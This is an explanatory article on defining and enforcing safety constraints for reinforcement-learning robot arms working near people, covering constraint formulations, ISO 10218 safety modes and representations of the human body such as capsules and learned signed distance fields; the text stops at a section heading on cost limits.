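# Humans as moving, jointed obstacles in robot reinforcement learning: how safety constraints around people are defined and enforced

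## Robot learning near people and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot tries movements, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score well. When a person shares the workspace, the robot also needs a description of the human body, which is articulated (made of parts that move independently at joints), and a rule for which robot motions are allowed around it.

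In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm's controller in simulation, then tested it on a real robot that had to carry a cup of water upright across a table where a person was sitting. The person was looking at a phone and paying the robot no attention. Halfway through the delivery, the person reached for an orange, putting a forearm in a path that had been clear half a second earlier. The robot had to avoid the forearm without tipping the cup, and it had no advance warning of the reach.

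### Learning by trial and error

The state is all the information the robot takes into account at one moment. For the cup task, it includes the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the place where the cup should go, and something about the person's pose (the position of the body and the angles of its joints). The designer chooses how much information about the person to include. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) train a six-jointed arm beside a working person, and their learning algorithm receives the positions of the person's wrists and head relative to the tip of the arm. It does not receive the positions of the elbows, so the learned part of the system cannot respond to an elbow directly, and a separate safety check has to cover the rest of the body.

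An action is the command the robot sends for the next step. In Liu and colleagues' arm-reaching tasks, the action is a velocity for each joint, updated 30 times a second. Thumm and Althoff use target joint positions, updated less often.

The reward is a number that the robot receives after each action. In the cup task, it drops as the hand gets farther from the target and as the cup tilts. Thumm and Althoff use a sparser reward of 0 when the arm has reached its goal and −1 at every other step, which favors reaching the goal quickly. A reward based only on the goal doesn't account for the person, so the highest-scoring route may well make the robot hit someone's forearm.

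The policy is the learned rule the robot uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish).

Learning by trial and error requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results the robot does not yet know. People have good reason to be nervous about it. Thumm and Althoff begin training with a stretch of completely random actions, which is normal practice, and a random command can send the arm at speed in a direction no one chose, before the policy has any experience of people. Liu and colleagues trained the cup task for 2 million steps, which at 30 steps a second would be about 18.5 hours of continuous movement. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), says exploration can harm the robot, its surroundings and nearby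 people. It separates safe exploration, which concerns the learning period, from safe execution, which concerns the finished policy in use. Simulation moves most of the exploration away from real people, but it leaves open whether the finished policy will be safe around them.

### Why a person is harder to avoid than a shelf

Liu and colleagues also trained their robot to reach into a bookcase. A bookcase has an awkward shape, but the shape doesn't change, so an engineer can calculate the distance from any point in the room to the nearest board before the robot moves.

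Nothing comparable works for a person, because the body changes shape as the person moves. A hand can cross the table while the torso stays still, so where someone is standing is a poor guide to where their hand will be when the robot's arm arrives. Limbs can also move far in the time the robot's arm takes to brake.

Unlike a bookcase, a person has intentions, which the robot cannot observe. Thumm and Althoff write that formal safety around humans remained an open problem because people move unpredictably and the body has many degrees of freedom. Liu and colleagues simplify the problem in simulation by assuming that the person behaves as if the robot did not exist. They acknowledge that a real person would probably try to avoid the robot, at least to some extent. This should mostly help, but a person who flinches can also move into the arm's new path.

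Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, point out that body parts differ in the contact force they can endure, and that a trapped body part is worse off than one that can move away. A single limit on how hard the robot may hit a person therefore has to suit the most fragile part it might hit, unless the robot can detect which part is in front of it.

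### Three meanings of a safety constraint

Researchers usually formulate the learning problem as a constrained Markov decision process, which has a reward to maximise and separate constraints to respect. Liu and colleagues define it by six items, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, \gamma, R, \mathcal{C} \rangle$. $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the possible states and actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action (the "Markov" property). $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, above 0 and at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of constraint functions $c_i$, each of which maps a state to a number. A state satisfies a constraint if that number is zero or less. For instance, $c = 0.1 - d$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between arm and person, requires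 the arm to stay at least 10 cm away.

Keeping $\mathcal{C}$ separate from $R$ is attractive because the designer no longer has to decide how much faster a delivery must be to justify a bruised wrist. But the formalism does not define what it means to respect the constraints, and people who all call their robots "safe" can be promising quite different things.

**A limit on expected cost.** The usual reading in the literature on constrained learning is an average. Give every collision a cost of 1 and every other moment a cost of 0, call this cost $k$, and require

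$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, k(s_t)\right] \le d .$$

The left side is the expected total cost of an episode, and $d$ is the limit. Suppose $d = 0.01$ and there is no discounting. A policy that averages 0.01 collisions per episode meets the limit, but it produces about 100 collisions over 10,000 episodes. If each episode has 500 steps at 30 steps a second, as in the arm-reaching tasks of Liu and colleagues, 10,000 episodes last about 46 hours. The robot would then hit the person about twice an hour.

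An average also does not constrain which episodes the collisions occur in. If the person reaches across the arm's path in only 1 episode out of 100, a policy that hits them every time still averages 0.01 collisions per episode. Discounting loosens the constraint further, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step 300 counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

Even with $d$ set to zero, an algorithm that learns which actions incur a cost only by incurring it needs some collisions to learn from. A limit of zero prevents collisions in theory, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it practically never occurs, but the algorithm has to estimate that average from episodes it has already run.

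**A constraint at every step.** Liu and colleagues ask for something stricter:

$$c_i(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every constraint } i \text{ and every time step } t .$$

Under this requirement, a good episode cannot make up for a bad one, and this applies throughout learning, not only to the finished policy. The cup-delivery system did not fully meet the requirement, averaging about nine collisions over its 2 million simulated training steps.

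A subtler limitation is that the condition concerns only the states that actually occur. A state can satisfy it even if a violation can no longer be avoided. Thumm and colleagues give 1.6 m/s as an example of a maximum speed for a body part. At that speed, a hand moves about 5 cm between control steps at 30 steps a second. If the robot arm needs, say, 0.3 seconds to brake, the hand moves 48 cm in that time. A robot arm 11 cm from the hand satisfies the 10 cm rule now but may have no action that will satisfy it at the next step.

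**A constraint for every human motion within stated bounds.** Thumm and Althoff deal with this by looking at everything the person could do before the robot has come to rest. Their central quantity is the reachable occupancy: all the space a body could occupy during a time interval, given stated limits on its motion. Write $\mathcal{O}^{h}$ for the person's reachable occupancy and $\mathcal{O}^{r}$ for the space the robot sweeps through. The requirement is

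$$\mathcal{O}^{h}(\tau) \cap \mathcal{O}^{r}(\tau) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every short interval } \tau \text{ until the robot stands still.}$$

If the two regions never overlap, no permitted human motion leads to a collision with a moving robot, whatever the person intends. Thumm and Althoff want a guarantee this strong because they consider even a very low chance of collision unacceptable when the obstacle is a person.

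The guarantee depends on its stated bounds. Thumm and Althoff assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s and that the robot can measure every joint position to within a known error. The guarantee does not cover a person who lunges faster than that or whom the sensors lose. It also covers only collisions with a *moving* robot. Someone can still walk into an arm that has stopped, and the method counts that as safe behaviour by the arm. Allowing for every possible reach also reduces performance, since the arm will sometimes brake for reaches that never happen.

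### The two safety modes in the ISO standards

Industrial robot engineers had to decide what counts as safe long before anyone proposed controlling a robot with a learned policy, and the papers on robot learning use two concepts from that work.

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. Traditionally, a light curtain around the workspace halts the robot as soon as someone crosses it. Continuously tracking the person's pose can let the robot keep operating with people much closer, and Thumm and colleagues report that such methods allow this at a distance of only about 0.2 m. Thumm and Althoff's no-overlap requirement formalizes speed and separation monitoring.

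In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person while moving, as long as the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays below set limits. Thumm and colleagues express this by letting the two regions overlap if the kinetic energy of the robot link in question stays below the injury threshold for the body part it could hit.

Both modes restrict what may happen on each occasion. A limit on expected cost, such as a maximum number of collisions per 10,000 episodes, is therefore not enough alone for a policy to meet either mode, however low the limit is.

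Both definitions come from ISO 10218, the industrial robot safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The learning papers cite drafts of it. Thumm and Althoff cite a 2021 version of Part 1, which must have been a draft because no edition appeared between 2011 and 2025. Thumm and colleagues cite the 2024 final draft of Part 2. ISO published the final versions of both parts in February 2025. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, which covers the robot itself, the series now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification on human-robot collaboration. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers the complete installation, has a normative annex (one that forms part of the requirements) on separation distance and an informative annex on contact limits.

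The new edition gained legal standing in the European Union on 7 September 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission repeals the listing from 20 January 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Directive. A presumption under the Regulation will require a separate listing.

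On learned controllers the standard offers little that is specific. The contents and the lists of main changes in both parts include cybersecurity, functional safety and collaborative applications, but no item on machine learning or artificial intelligence. Part 1 defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", wording broad enough to take in an arm that runs a learned policy. Three general provisions matter more for such an arm:

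- Only an application can count as collaborative, never a robot alone. The application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the arm. If a learned policy is (part of) the task program, then retraining it plausibly changes the thing that someone validated.
- The functions that make collaboration safe can be in the robot, in a separate protective device, or in both. They also have to be dependable. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an explainer by a member of ISO's robotics committee, gives the default reliability grade for a protective stop as performance level d. This seems to favour designs in which a learned policy proposes motions and a separate, conventionally engineered component can stop them.
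- Part 1 covers workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. It does not apply to consumer products, healthcare robots or service robots in places open to the public. The cup-carrying robot would be within its scope in a warehouse canteen closed to visitors and outside it in someone's kitchen.

### Four positions

So the standards specify what has to be true when a person and a moving arm come close, and leave open how a robot that learns should make it true. Researchers have taken four main positions on that:

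- Let the robot learn caution, by adding penalties for dangerous behaviour to the reward or by limiting its expected cost.
- Restrict the robot's actions according to its distance from the body, so that the policy can only choose among motions that respect the constraint at the current step.
- Check each motion against everything the person could do next, and brake whenever the check fails.
- Allow contact, and limit the energy with which the robot can strike each part of the body.

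## How a moving human body is represented

All four positions need a description of the space the person's body occupies. To keep a robot arm 10 cm from a forearm, a controller needs an updated distance between them at every control step. At 30 steps a second, it has about 33 milliseconds to get each update.

A body model turns the person's pose, often measured by motion capture (tracking by a calibrated set of cameras or sensors), into a solid shape. Researchers use anything from a single ball around the hand to a neural network that traces the fingers. More detail lets the robot work closer to the person, but it usually takes more computing time and isn't automatically safer. A detailed model approximates the skin and will sometimes place the surface slightly inside it, whereas an engineer can make a crude shape big enough to contain the whole body.

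Many controllers also need the gradient of the distance, which is the direction in which the distance grows fastest and its rate of growth in that direction. A controller can stop the arm using the distance alone, and adding the gradient lets it steer the arm away from the person.

### Points and spheres

The model that needs the least computation represents the body as a few tracked points, such as the wrist and head positions that Thumm and Althoff give their learning algorithm. The distance between two points takes almost no time to compute, and its gradient is the direction from one to the other. But a point has no size, so points alone don't enclose any part of the body.

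A sphere around the point supplies the size. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) puts one sphere around the operator's hand and one cylinder around the robot's last link and tool, because simple shapes keep the calculation fast. The distance is

$$d = \lVert o - c \rVert - r_{\text{cyl}},$$

where $o$ is the centre of the hand sphere and $c$ is the nearest point on the cylinder's axis. The formula subtracts the cylinder's radius but not the hand's, so the minimum distance that the controller enforces has to include the size of the hand. The elbow, the head and the rest of the person do not appear in it at all. That may be acceptable for a handover in which only the hand comes near, but people do lean in.

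Covering a whole body takes many spheres because limbs are long and thin. Four evenly spaced spheres with a radius of 6 cm just about cover a forearm 25 cm long with a radius of 5 cm. Spheres with a radius of 5.5 cm fit more tightly, but it takes six of them. The distance from each robot shape to each human shape has to be calculated, so doubling the number of shapes in both models quadruples the number of calculations. In the paper on the cup-carrying robot, Liu and colleagues give this growth as their reason for rejecting simple shapes as a model of a person. This seems overstated for a modest model, since 10 shapes on the robot and 15 on the person make only 150 pairs.

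The gradient is a bigger problem. It points away from the nearest sphere, so its direction can change abruptly when a different sphere becomes the nearest, making a robot that follows it jerk.

### Capsules on a skeleton

A capsule is a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. It suits a limb much better than a row of spheres because one capsule can run the length of a bone. The master's thesis *Learning Geometric Constraints for Safe Robot Interactions* (Zhang, 2022) describes an earlier method by Corrales and colleagues that encloses every link of the person and the robot in a capsule and varies the capsule's thickness with the link's speed.

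The distance calculation is short. Let the capsule's axis run from $a$ to $b$, let its radius be $r$, and let $p$ be a point on the robot. First find how far along the axis the nearest point lies, as a fraction:

$$t = \frac{(p-a)\cdot(b-a)}{\lVert b-a\rVert^2}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1.}$$

The gap is then the distance from $p$ to that nearest point, minus the radius:

$$\text{gap} = \lVert p - (a + t\,(b-a)) \rVert - r .$$

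Suppose a forearm's axis runs from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(0.25, 0, 0)$ m with a radius of 0.05 m, and a robot point is at $(0.10, 0.30, 0)$ m. Then $t = (0.10 \times 0.25)/0.25^2 = 0.4$, and the nearest point on the axis is $(0.10, 0, 0)$. The robot point is 0.30 m from the axis, so subtracting the forearm's radius leaves a gap of 0.25 m. If the robot part is a ball or capsule with a radius of 0.06 m around that point, the gap shrinks to 0.19 m. The gradient is $(0, 1, 0)$, so each centimetre the robot moves in the $y$ direction adds a centimetre to the gap. Outside a single capsule, this direction changes smoothly. It can jump when the nearest capsule changes, say from the forearm to the torso, but this happens less often than with spheres because a body needs far fewer capsules.

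If the robot point moves to $(0.40, 0, 0)$, the fraction is 1.6, which the formula limits to 1, and the calculated gap is $0.15 - 0.05 = 0.10$ m. But the forearm's axis ends at the wrist, and an adult's outstretched hand extends about 18 cm further, so the robot is already touching the person's fingers.

Capsules enclose a body only if there are enough of them and they are thick enough. *Safe Human-to-Humanoid Motion Imitation Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) fits seven capsules to tracked skeleton points, one for the torso and one for each upper arm, forearm and thigh. It has no separate capsule for the head, the hands or the lower legs. That may be enough for a humanoid that copies someone's movements, but it would be an odd choice for a robot arm that works at head height. The paper's controller also treats the human capsules as fixed during each control step. A stricter approach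 expands them to cover everywhere the limb could go during that step.

Thick capsules include empty space around the person. A chest 32 cm wide and 22 cm deep needs a capsule with a radius of at least 16 cm, which leaves 5 cm of empty air in front of the breastbone that the robot may not enter. This hardly matters for an arm working half a metre away, but an oversized hand capsule can make it impossible for a robot to hand someone a bottle.

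### The SMPL mesh

SMPL (the Skinned Multi-Person Linear model) is a parametric 3D model of the human body. It takes a set of shape parameters $\beta$, which describe the person's build, and a set of pose parameters $\theta$, which describe how the joints are turned, and it outputs a surface of connected triangles:

$$X = \mathcal{M}(\beta, \theta).$$

*PoseShield* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMPL and its successors as the standard way to represent bodies in pose estimation and motion generation. Much existing software already outputs SMPL poses, which makes the model convenient for robotics.

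The mesh has a realistic human shape, down to the ears, but it does not necessarily enclose the whole person. The parameters $\beta$ and $\theta$ do not describe a loose sleeve, a ponytail or a screwdriver, and the surface follows the modelled skin with no added margin.

Meshes are also awkward to compute with. Finding the exact distance to one means searching thousands of triangles for the nearest, and they all move whenever the person does. Testing whether two meshes intersect gives only a yes or no, which, as Li and colleagues point out, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A small change of pose usually leaves the answer the same, so a controller can't use it to choose which way to move.

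Li and colleagues study bodies that intersect themselves, a common fault in computer-generated motion, and trace how researchers in that field have modelled the body. Early work used capsules. Later researchers penalised overlaps in the body mesh, and more recently they turned to neural networks. But recent work on training motion generators has returned to simpler shapes, using spheres for efficiency.

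### Signed distance fields

A signed distance field is a function that gives a point's distance to a surface, positive outside the body and negative inside. The capsule formula is already a signed distance field. The points with the value 0.2 m form a smooth shell 20 cm outside the person, and a designer can require the robot to stay outside it. When the distances are exact, the gradient has length 1 wherever it exists, because moving a centimetre straight away from a surface adds a centimetre to the distance.

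The distance from a point to a posed human mesh has no short formula, so researchers train a neural network to approximate it from many examples. The network takes a point and a pose and outputs a distance. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, gives the gradient of that distance. The network can process many points at once on a graphics card.

The slides for Liu's *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* describe a trade-off between representing the body with simple shapes and with neural networks. Simple shapes are easy to compute and give a sensible distance everywhere, but they scale badly to complicated geometry. Networks capture complicated shapes well close to the surface but extrapolate poorly. A network trained only on points within half a metre of a body can output meaningless distances at three metres.

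### ReDSDF

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized Deep Signed Distance Fields for Reactive Motion Generation*, get around this by using the network only near the body. Their method, ReDSDF, blends two distances:

$$d_q(x) = (1-\sigma)\, f_\theta(x, q) + \sigma\, \lVert x - x_c \rVert .$$

Here $x$ is a point in space, $q$ is the person's pose, and $f_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the distance from $x$ to the skin. The second distance is from $x$ to $x_c$, a fixed centre, which for a person is the pelvis. The reasoning is that the distance to the centre is a good enough approximation when $x$ is too far away for the details of the body to matter.

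The switching function $\sigma$ decides how much each distance counts:

$$\sigma(x, q) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\alpha\,(\lVert x - x_c \rVert - \rho)\big).$$

The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero, so the two distances count equally at a distance $\rho$ from the pelvis. The network's distance counts more closer in, and the distance to the centre counts more further out. The number $\alpha$ sets how sharply this weighting changes. Both $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are outputs of the network and can vary with the point and the pose, but the design keeps $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1.5 m and $\alpha$ above zero.

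The training data come from AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings in SMPL form. Liu and colleagues chose 10,000 poses and used SMPL to produce a mesh for each. From every triangle in the mesh, they took a surface point and its normal (the direction straight out of the skin), then shifted the point along the normal by a series of set distances. Zhang's thesis, which describes the same model, gives an example series from 10 cm inside the body to 50 cm outside, with most of the steps close to the skin.

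A point shifted 5 cm outwards should be 5 cm from the body, so its correct label is known in advance. This label can be wrong in tight places, where a point shifted 20 cm out from the ribs can land inside an arm. The procedure discards any shifted point whose nearest surface point isn't the one it came from. Armpits and gaps between fingers lose many points this way, so the remaining points there get extra weight. If only two of five remain, each counts 2.5 times. Zhang keeps 80,000 points per pose, or 800 million in all, and training took just over three days. The network's input is 63 pose numbers, which leave out the fingers and the rotation of the body as a whole.

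Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss summed over the data points:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \Big[\, \omega\,(\bar d - d)^2 \;+\; \lVert D\,\bar n \rVert^2 + \lVert N\,\nabla d \rVert^2 \;+\; \gamma \rho^2 \,\Big].$$

- $\omega(\bar d - d)^2$ is the weighted squared difference between the correct distance $\bar d$ and the output $d$.
- $\lVert D\,\bar n \rVert^2 + \lVert N\,\nabla d \rVert^2$ compares the field's gradient with the normal $\bar n$. $D$ picks out whatever part of the normal is perpendicular to the gradient, and $N$ picks out whatever part of the gradient is perpendicular to the normal, so both vanish when the two are parallel. This fixes the line along which the robot gets pushed, though not the length of the gradient, which has to come out right through the distances.
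- $\gamma\rho^2$, with $\gamma = 0.02$, penalises a large switching distance. Zhang reports that without it the switch drifts a long way out and the network overfits (it matches the training points at the expense of new ones).

### When the switch comes too early

Any point outside the body is farther from the person's pelvis than from their skin. If ReDSDF switches to the pelvis distance too early, it therefore overestimates the gap between the robot and the person, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. An outstretched hand is the worst case because it is the part farthest from the pelvis and often the part closest to the robot.

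Suppose the fingertips are 0.90 m from the pelvis and a robot point is 0.10 m beyond them, in line with both. Its distance to the centre is 1.00 m. If the network's own estimate is perfect, the overestimate is $\sigma \times (1.00 - 0.10)$. With $\alpha = 10$, which is within the range that Zhang illustrates, the results are:

| Switching distance $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | True gap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
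| 1.5 m | 0.007 | 0.10 m | 0.11 m |
| 1.2 m | 0.12 | 0.10 m | 0.21 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.50 | 0.10 m | 0.55 m |
| 0.8 m | 0.88 | 0.10 m | 0.89 m |

Only the largest permitted value of $\rho$ gives an acceptable answer here, but the last term of the loss penalizes larger values. Reducing $\rho$ from 1.5 to 0.5 m lowers the loss by $0.02 \times (2.25 - 0.25) = 0.04$, as much as a 20 cm error adds at a point of ordinary weight.

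The trained model is probably much better than the table suggests. Training compares the *blended* output with the correct distance, so near the training points the network can learn a larger $\rho$ for outstretched arms, or lower its own estimate to compensate. The risk of overestimating is greater outside the training data, such as for poses unlike any of the 10,000 or points more than half a metre from the skin. At that range, an overestimate is harmless under a rule about keeping 10 cm away, but could be harmful under one that compares the gap with the robot arm's braking distance.

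Zhang tested ReDSDF on AMASS movements that had not contributed any training points. The root-mean-square error was 0.00499, about 5 mm if the units are metres, as in SMPL. The thesis also compares ReDSDF with two earlier networks on a human body in a fixed pose. DeepSDF, which reconstructs surfaces, had an error of 0.00592, and ECoMaNN, which learns constraints for motion planning, had an error of 0.00832. The thesis again lists 0.00499 for ReDSDF, although the two tests are supposed to use different versions of the network, so the comparison may be unreliable. When the object was a sofa, DeepSDF was slightly more accurate than ReDSDF.

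A root-mean-square error of 5 mm is a good result for the typical point but gives little information about the worst one. The error would be the same if one test point in 10,000 were wrong by half a metre and all the others were perfect. The measure also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although only overestimates can hurt someone.

### ReDSDF in a controller

Liu and colleagues tested the field in a controller that pushes selected points on the robot away from obstacles. The push starts at a chosen distance $\kappa$ and grows to a speed $\bar v$ at contact:

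$$\dot x = \bar v \left(1 - \frac{d}{\kappa}\right) \nabla d .$$

Different settings of $\kappa$ and $\bar v$ gave a task-oriented version and a cautious one. In the first experiment, a two-armed robot reached for targets without hitting itself, and the baseline modelled the robot with 30 spheres. The second experiment put a simulated person in the workspace, who replayed movements recorded from a real person and never reacted to the robot. The robot had to reach up to nine targets in sequence, and the baseline here used only the position of the person's hand. Each version ran 1,000 times.

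| | No avoidance | Baseline, task-oriented | ReDSDF, task-oriented | Baseline, cautious | ReDSDF, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone: runs with a collision | 548 | 49 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot alone: targets reached | 44.8% | 80.9% | 82.6% | 38.3% | 73.2% |
| With a person: runs with a collision | 935 | 171 | 95 | 86 | 27 |
| With a person: mean targets reached | 2.2 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

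The first experiment is the fairer test of a learned field against simple shapes, because both models covered the robot's body. The cautious versions both avoided every collision, but the one with spheres needed such strong pushes that it reached barely half as many targets as the one with ReDSDF. The spheres also made the robot jerk. Liu and colleagues summed the squared joint accelerations and got 812 for the task-oriented version with spheres and 12 for ReDSDF. ReDSDF was also faster, taking 3.3 milliseconds for 132 points on a graphics card, compared with 5.8 for the spheres. These timings are for the model of the robot. The human model takes more pose inputs but has the same hidden layers, so it is probably about as fast.

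The experiment with a person is weaker evidence about representations because ReDSDF represented the whole body, while the baseline represented only a hand. Much of the drop from 171 collisions to 95 could come from including the positions of the elbow and head. A dozen capsules would also have supplied those positions, but Liu and colleagues did not test that alternative.

Even the cautious version of ReDSDF hit the person in 27 of 1,000 runs. The results don't separate errors in the computed distance from weaknesses in the controller. Because the controller only pushes the robot away from the person, the robot can hit someone even when its distances are perfect. The cup-carrying robot uses the same human model but turns the distance into a hard restriction on the robot's actions instead.

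### Newer distance fields

The clearest recent advance in human distance fields comes from computer graphics. *VolumetricSMPL* (Mihajlovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the SMPL body into parts and gives each part its own small network. Another network sets the weights of these small networks to suit the body's current shape and pose. For a point near the body, each small network estimates the distance to its part, and the model outputs the smallest estimate.

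VolumetricSMPL took 15 milliseconds to process 60,000 points. COAP, the most accurate earlier model in the comparison, took 140 milliseconds and used six times as much memory. A robot controller needs far fewer points, so VolumetricSMPL should run within a 33-millisecond control step on similar hardware.

Mihajlovic and colleagues report a mean squared error of about $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which corresponds to roughly 6 mm. This is close to Zhang's figure for ReDSDF, but the tests are not comparable because Mihajlovic and colleagues used 316 bodies in deliberately extreme poses. The overlap between the modelled and true bodies (the region they share divided by the region covered by either) was 94.7%, against 94.3% for COAP. Their model therefore improves on COAP mostly by being faster and by outputting a distance. COAP outputs only whether a point is inside the body, which gives a poor gradient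 further from the body.

A usable gradient helped in generating human motion through scanned rooms. With COAP, the body penetrated the scenery by 2.78 cm on the collision measure used and stopped 16 cm from its goal. With VolumetricSMPL, the figures were 0.24 cm and 1 cm. The gradient does not account for all of the improvement, because COAP ran out of memory unless it checked only 16 frames of each 80-frame sequence.

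VolumetricSMPL encloses each body part in a box with 12.5% padding. For a point outside all the boxes, it returns the distance to the nearest box. Because each box contains its body part, this distance is never larger than the distance to the modelled skin, whereas ReDSDF's long-range approximation overestimates that distance. The two approximations take similarly little computation.

The boxes would need some work before a robot could use them. Taken literally, the published formula gives a distance that falls to zero as a point reaches a box, then jumps up to the network's estimate once the point is inside. A controller that follows the gradient would handle this jump badly. The padding also doesn't protect people at close range, because distances inside the boxes come from the network, which can overestimate or underestimate them.

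Li and colleagues' PoseShield addresses a different weakness, vanishing gradients. Its field is defined over poses instead of points in space, and is positive if a pose is free of self-collision and negative otherwise. Training pushes the length of the gradient towards 1 everywhere, the condition that ReDSDF's loss omits. Li and colleagues also prove that if the gradient's length differs from 1 by $\varepsilon$ on average, it differs by more than $\delta$ in at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\delta$ of the poses. With an average error of 0.05, for instance, at most 10% of poses can have an error above 0.5. PoseShield repaired 95.8% of the self-intersecting poses in their benchmark. A robotics version could help a controller that relies on gradients, although the bound doesn't identify which poses have large errors.

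### Accuracy and enclosure

For safety, the most useful measure of a learned field is how often it misses a collision. *A neural signed configuration distance function for path planning of picking manipulators* (2025) reports this for robot arms among obstacles, with no people involved. Its network correctly flagged more than 90% of the arm positions that were in collision, which the paper considers good enough for its purposes. That may well be enough for planning a path that another program will check. But missing close to one collision in ten is unacceptable if the obstacle is a person and nothing else checks the result. The figures reported for learned fields of the human body, such as root-mean-square error and overlap, don't distinguish missed collisions from false alarms.

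A safety margin can compensate for a field that overestimates distance. If the field never overestimates by more than 2 cm, keeping the robot at least 12 cm away as measured by the field guarantees a true distance of at least 10 cm. This guarantee requires a bound on the worst overestimate, which an average error does not provide.

The robot's side of the calculation needs a margin too. Like other distance fields, ReDSDF gives the distance to one point at a time, so Zhang proposes two ways to cover an arm. The first places points on the arm's surface, which leaves gaps between them. The second wraps the arm in spheres and subtracts each sphere's radius from the distance at its centre, which needs fewer queries. For surface points, *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) proves that enlarging the obstacles by the spacing of the sample points protects the whole robot body.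 For example, if distances are exact and every part of the arm is within 2 cm of a sample point, no part can be more than 2 cm closer to the person than its nearest sample point is. A learned field can violate this bound if its gradient has a magnitude greater than 1.

Capsules avoid most of these difficulties because their distance is exact. The only approximation is the shape, which an engineer can deliberately make larger than the body. Capsules therefore seem the better choice for stopping the robot in time. A learned field is more suitable for steering because it gives smooth motion close to the body.

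A robot could use the field's gradient to guide its arm and the capsules to determine when the arm must stop. An error in the field would then mostly slow the task. The capsules would still have to contain the person, which a designer can test by putting the SMPL mesh into thousands of AMASS poses and checking whether any skin sticks out. This test would miss a loose sleeve or a screwdriver, so the capsules need extra thickness for those, and more for errors in the measured pose.

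## Learning caution from penalties and cost limits

The first of the four positions is to lower the robot's score for collisions, so that training steers it away from movements that lead to them. Zhang and colleagues describe a common division of safe reinforcement learning, which goes back to a survey by García and Fernández, into methods that change what the robot optimises and methods that change how it explores. Penalties and cost limits are in the first group. The robot can still try any action, including one that swings its arm into someone's face, and it learns that the action was a mistake only from the score.

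### The case for learning caution

The mistakes happen in simulation, where they can't hurt anyone. Simulation also provides far more experience than a laboratory could. Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Move, Don't Think*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to dodge thrown balls, running 4,096 copies in parallel. A full training run had about 197 million steps, which is 38 days of experience at 60 steps a second.

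The robot also doesn't need an exact model of the person while it works. The simulator needs some kind of body for the robot to hit, but the finished policy can use whatever its sensors provide. One version of the dodgeball robot had 64 proximity sensors that each measured how close the ball was but not its direction. Averaged over training, robots with these sensors succeeded about 52% of the time, compared with 58% for robots given the ball's exact position.

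Penalties are attractive mainly because they let a policy learn to act early. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 200 points, the discount factor is 0.99, and the policy takes 30 steps a second. A collision two seconds away is then 60 steps away, so it counts as $200 \times 0.99^{60} \approx 109$ points against the current action. If people in the simulator usually lean forward before they reach, the policy can learn to make room when someone leans, whereas a controller that can only stop the robot has to wait until the person is nearly in the way.

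The policy may not need a separate prediction to do this. Kohlbrenner and colleagues gave some of their robots a forecast of when and where the ball would hit, and these robots learned more slowly than the others. But a thrown ball follows a much simpler path than a hand, so a forecast might be more useful around people.

There is also some evidence that avoidance learned in simulation works on real robots. In *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-jointed arm with a distance field as part of its input. The simulated obstacles never moved, yet the real arm avoided moving ones without further training. This is good evidence that fast reactions transfer, but it does not show that anticipation does, because a policy trained among stationary objects cannot learn how people move.

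### Penalties and early endings

The simplest mechanism subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each collision. Another ends the episode when the robot hits something, so the robot loses any reward it could still have earned.

Ending the episode after a collision discourages collisions only if the robot would earn more reward by continuing. At each step, the dodgeball robot earns 2 points for surviving and up to 10 for standing upright, and an episode lasts at most three seconds. If a ball hits it after one second, it loses up to 1,440 points in future reward, so it learns to dodge without an explicit collision penalty.

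Ending the episode at a collision can backfire when each step has a negative reward. Thumm and Althoff use a reward of −1 per step, end the episode on any collision, and consider a collision penalty not strictly necessary. A 60-step detour around a person then scores about −60, while a crash at step 20 scores about −20. A learning algorithm that assigns zero value to everything after the end of an episode, as is usual, would rate the crash higher. Thumm and Althoff's published training procedure doesn't store which steps ended an episode, so their robot may not have faced exactly this incentive. They also tried a large collision penalty on the version without a safety check, and it didn't help.

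### Cost limits and the Lagrangian method

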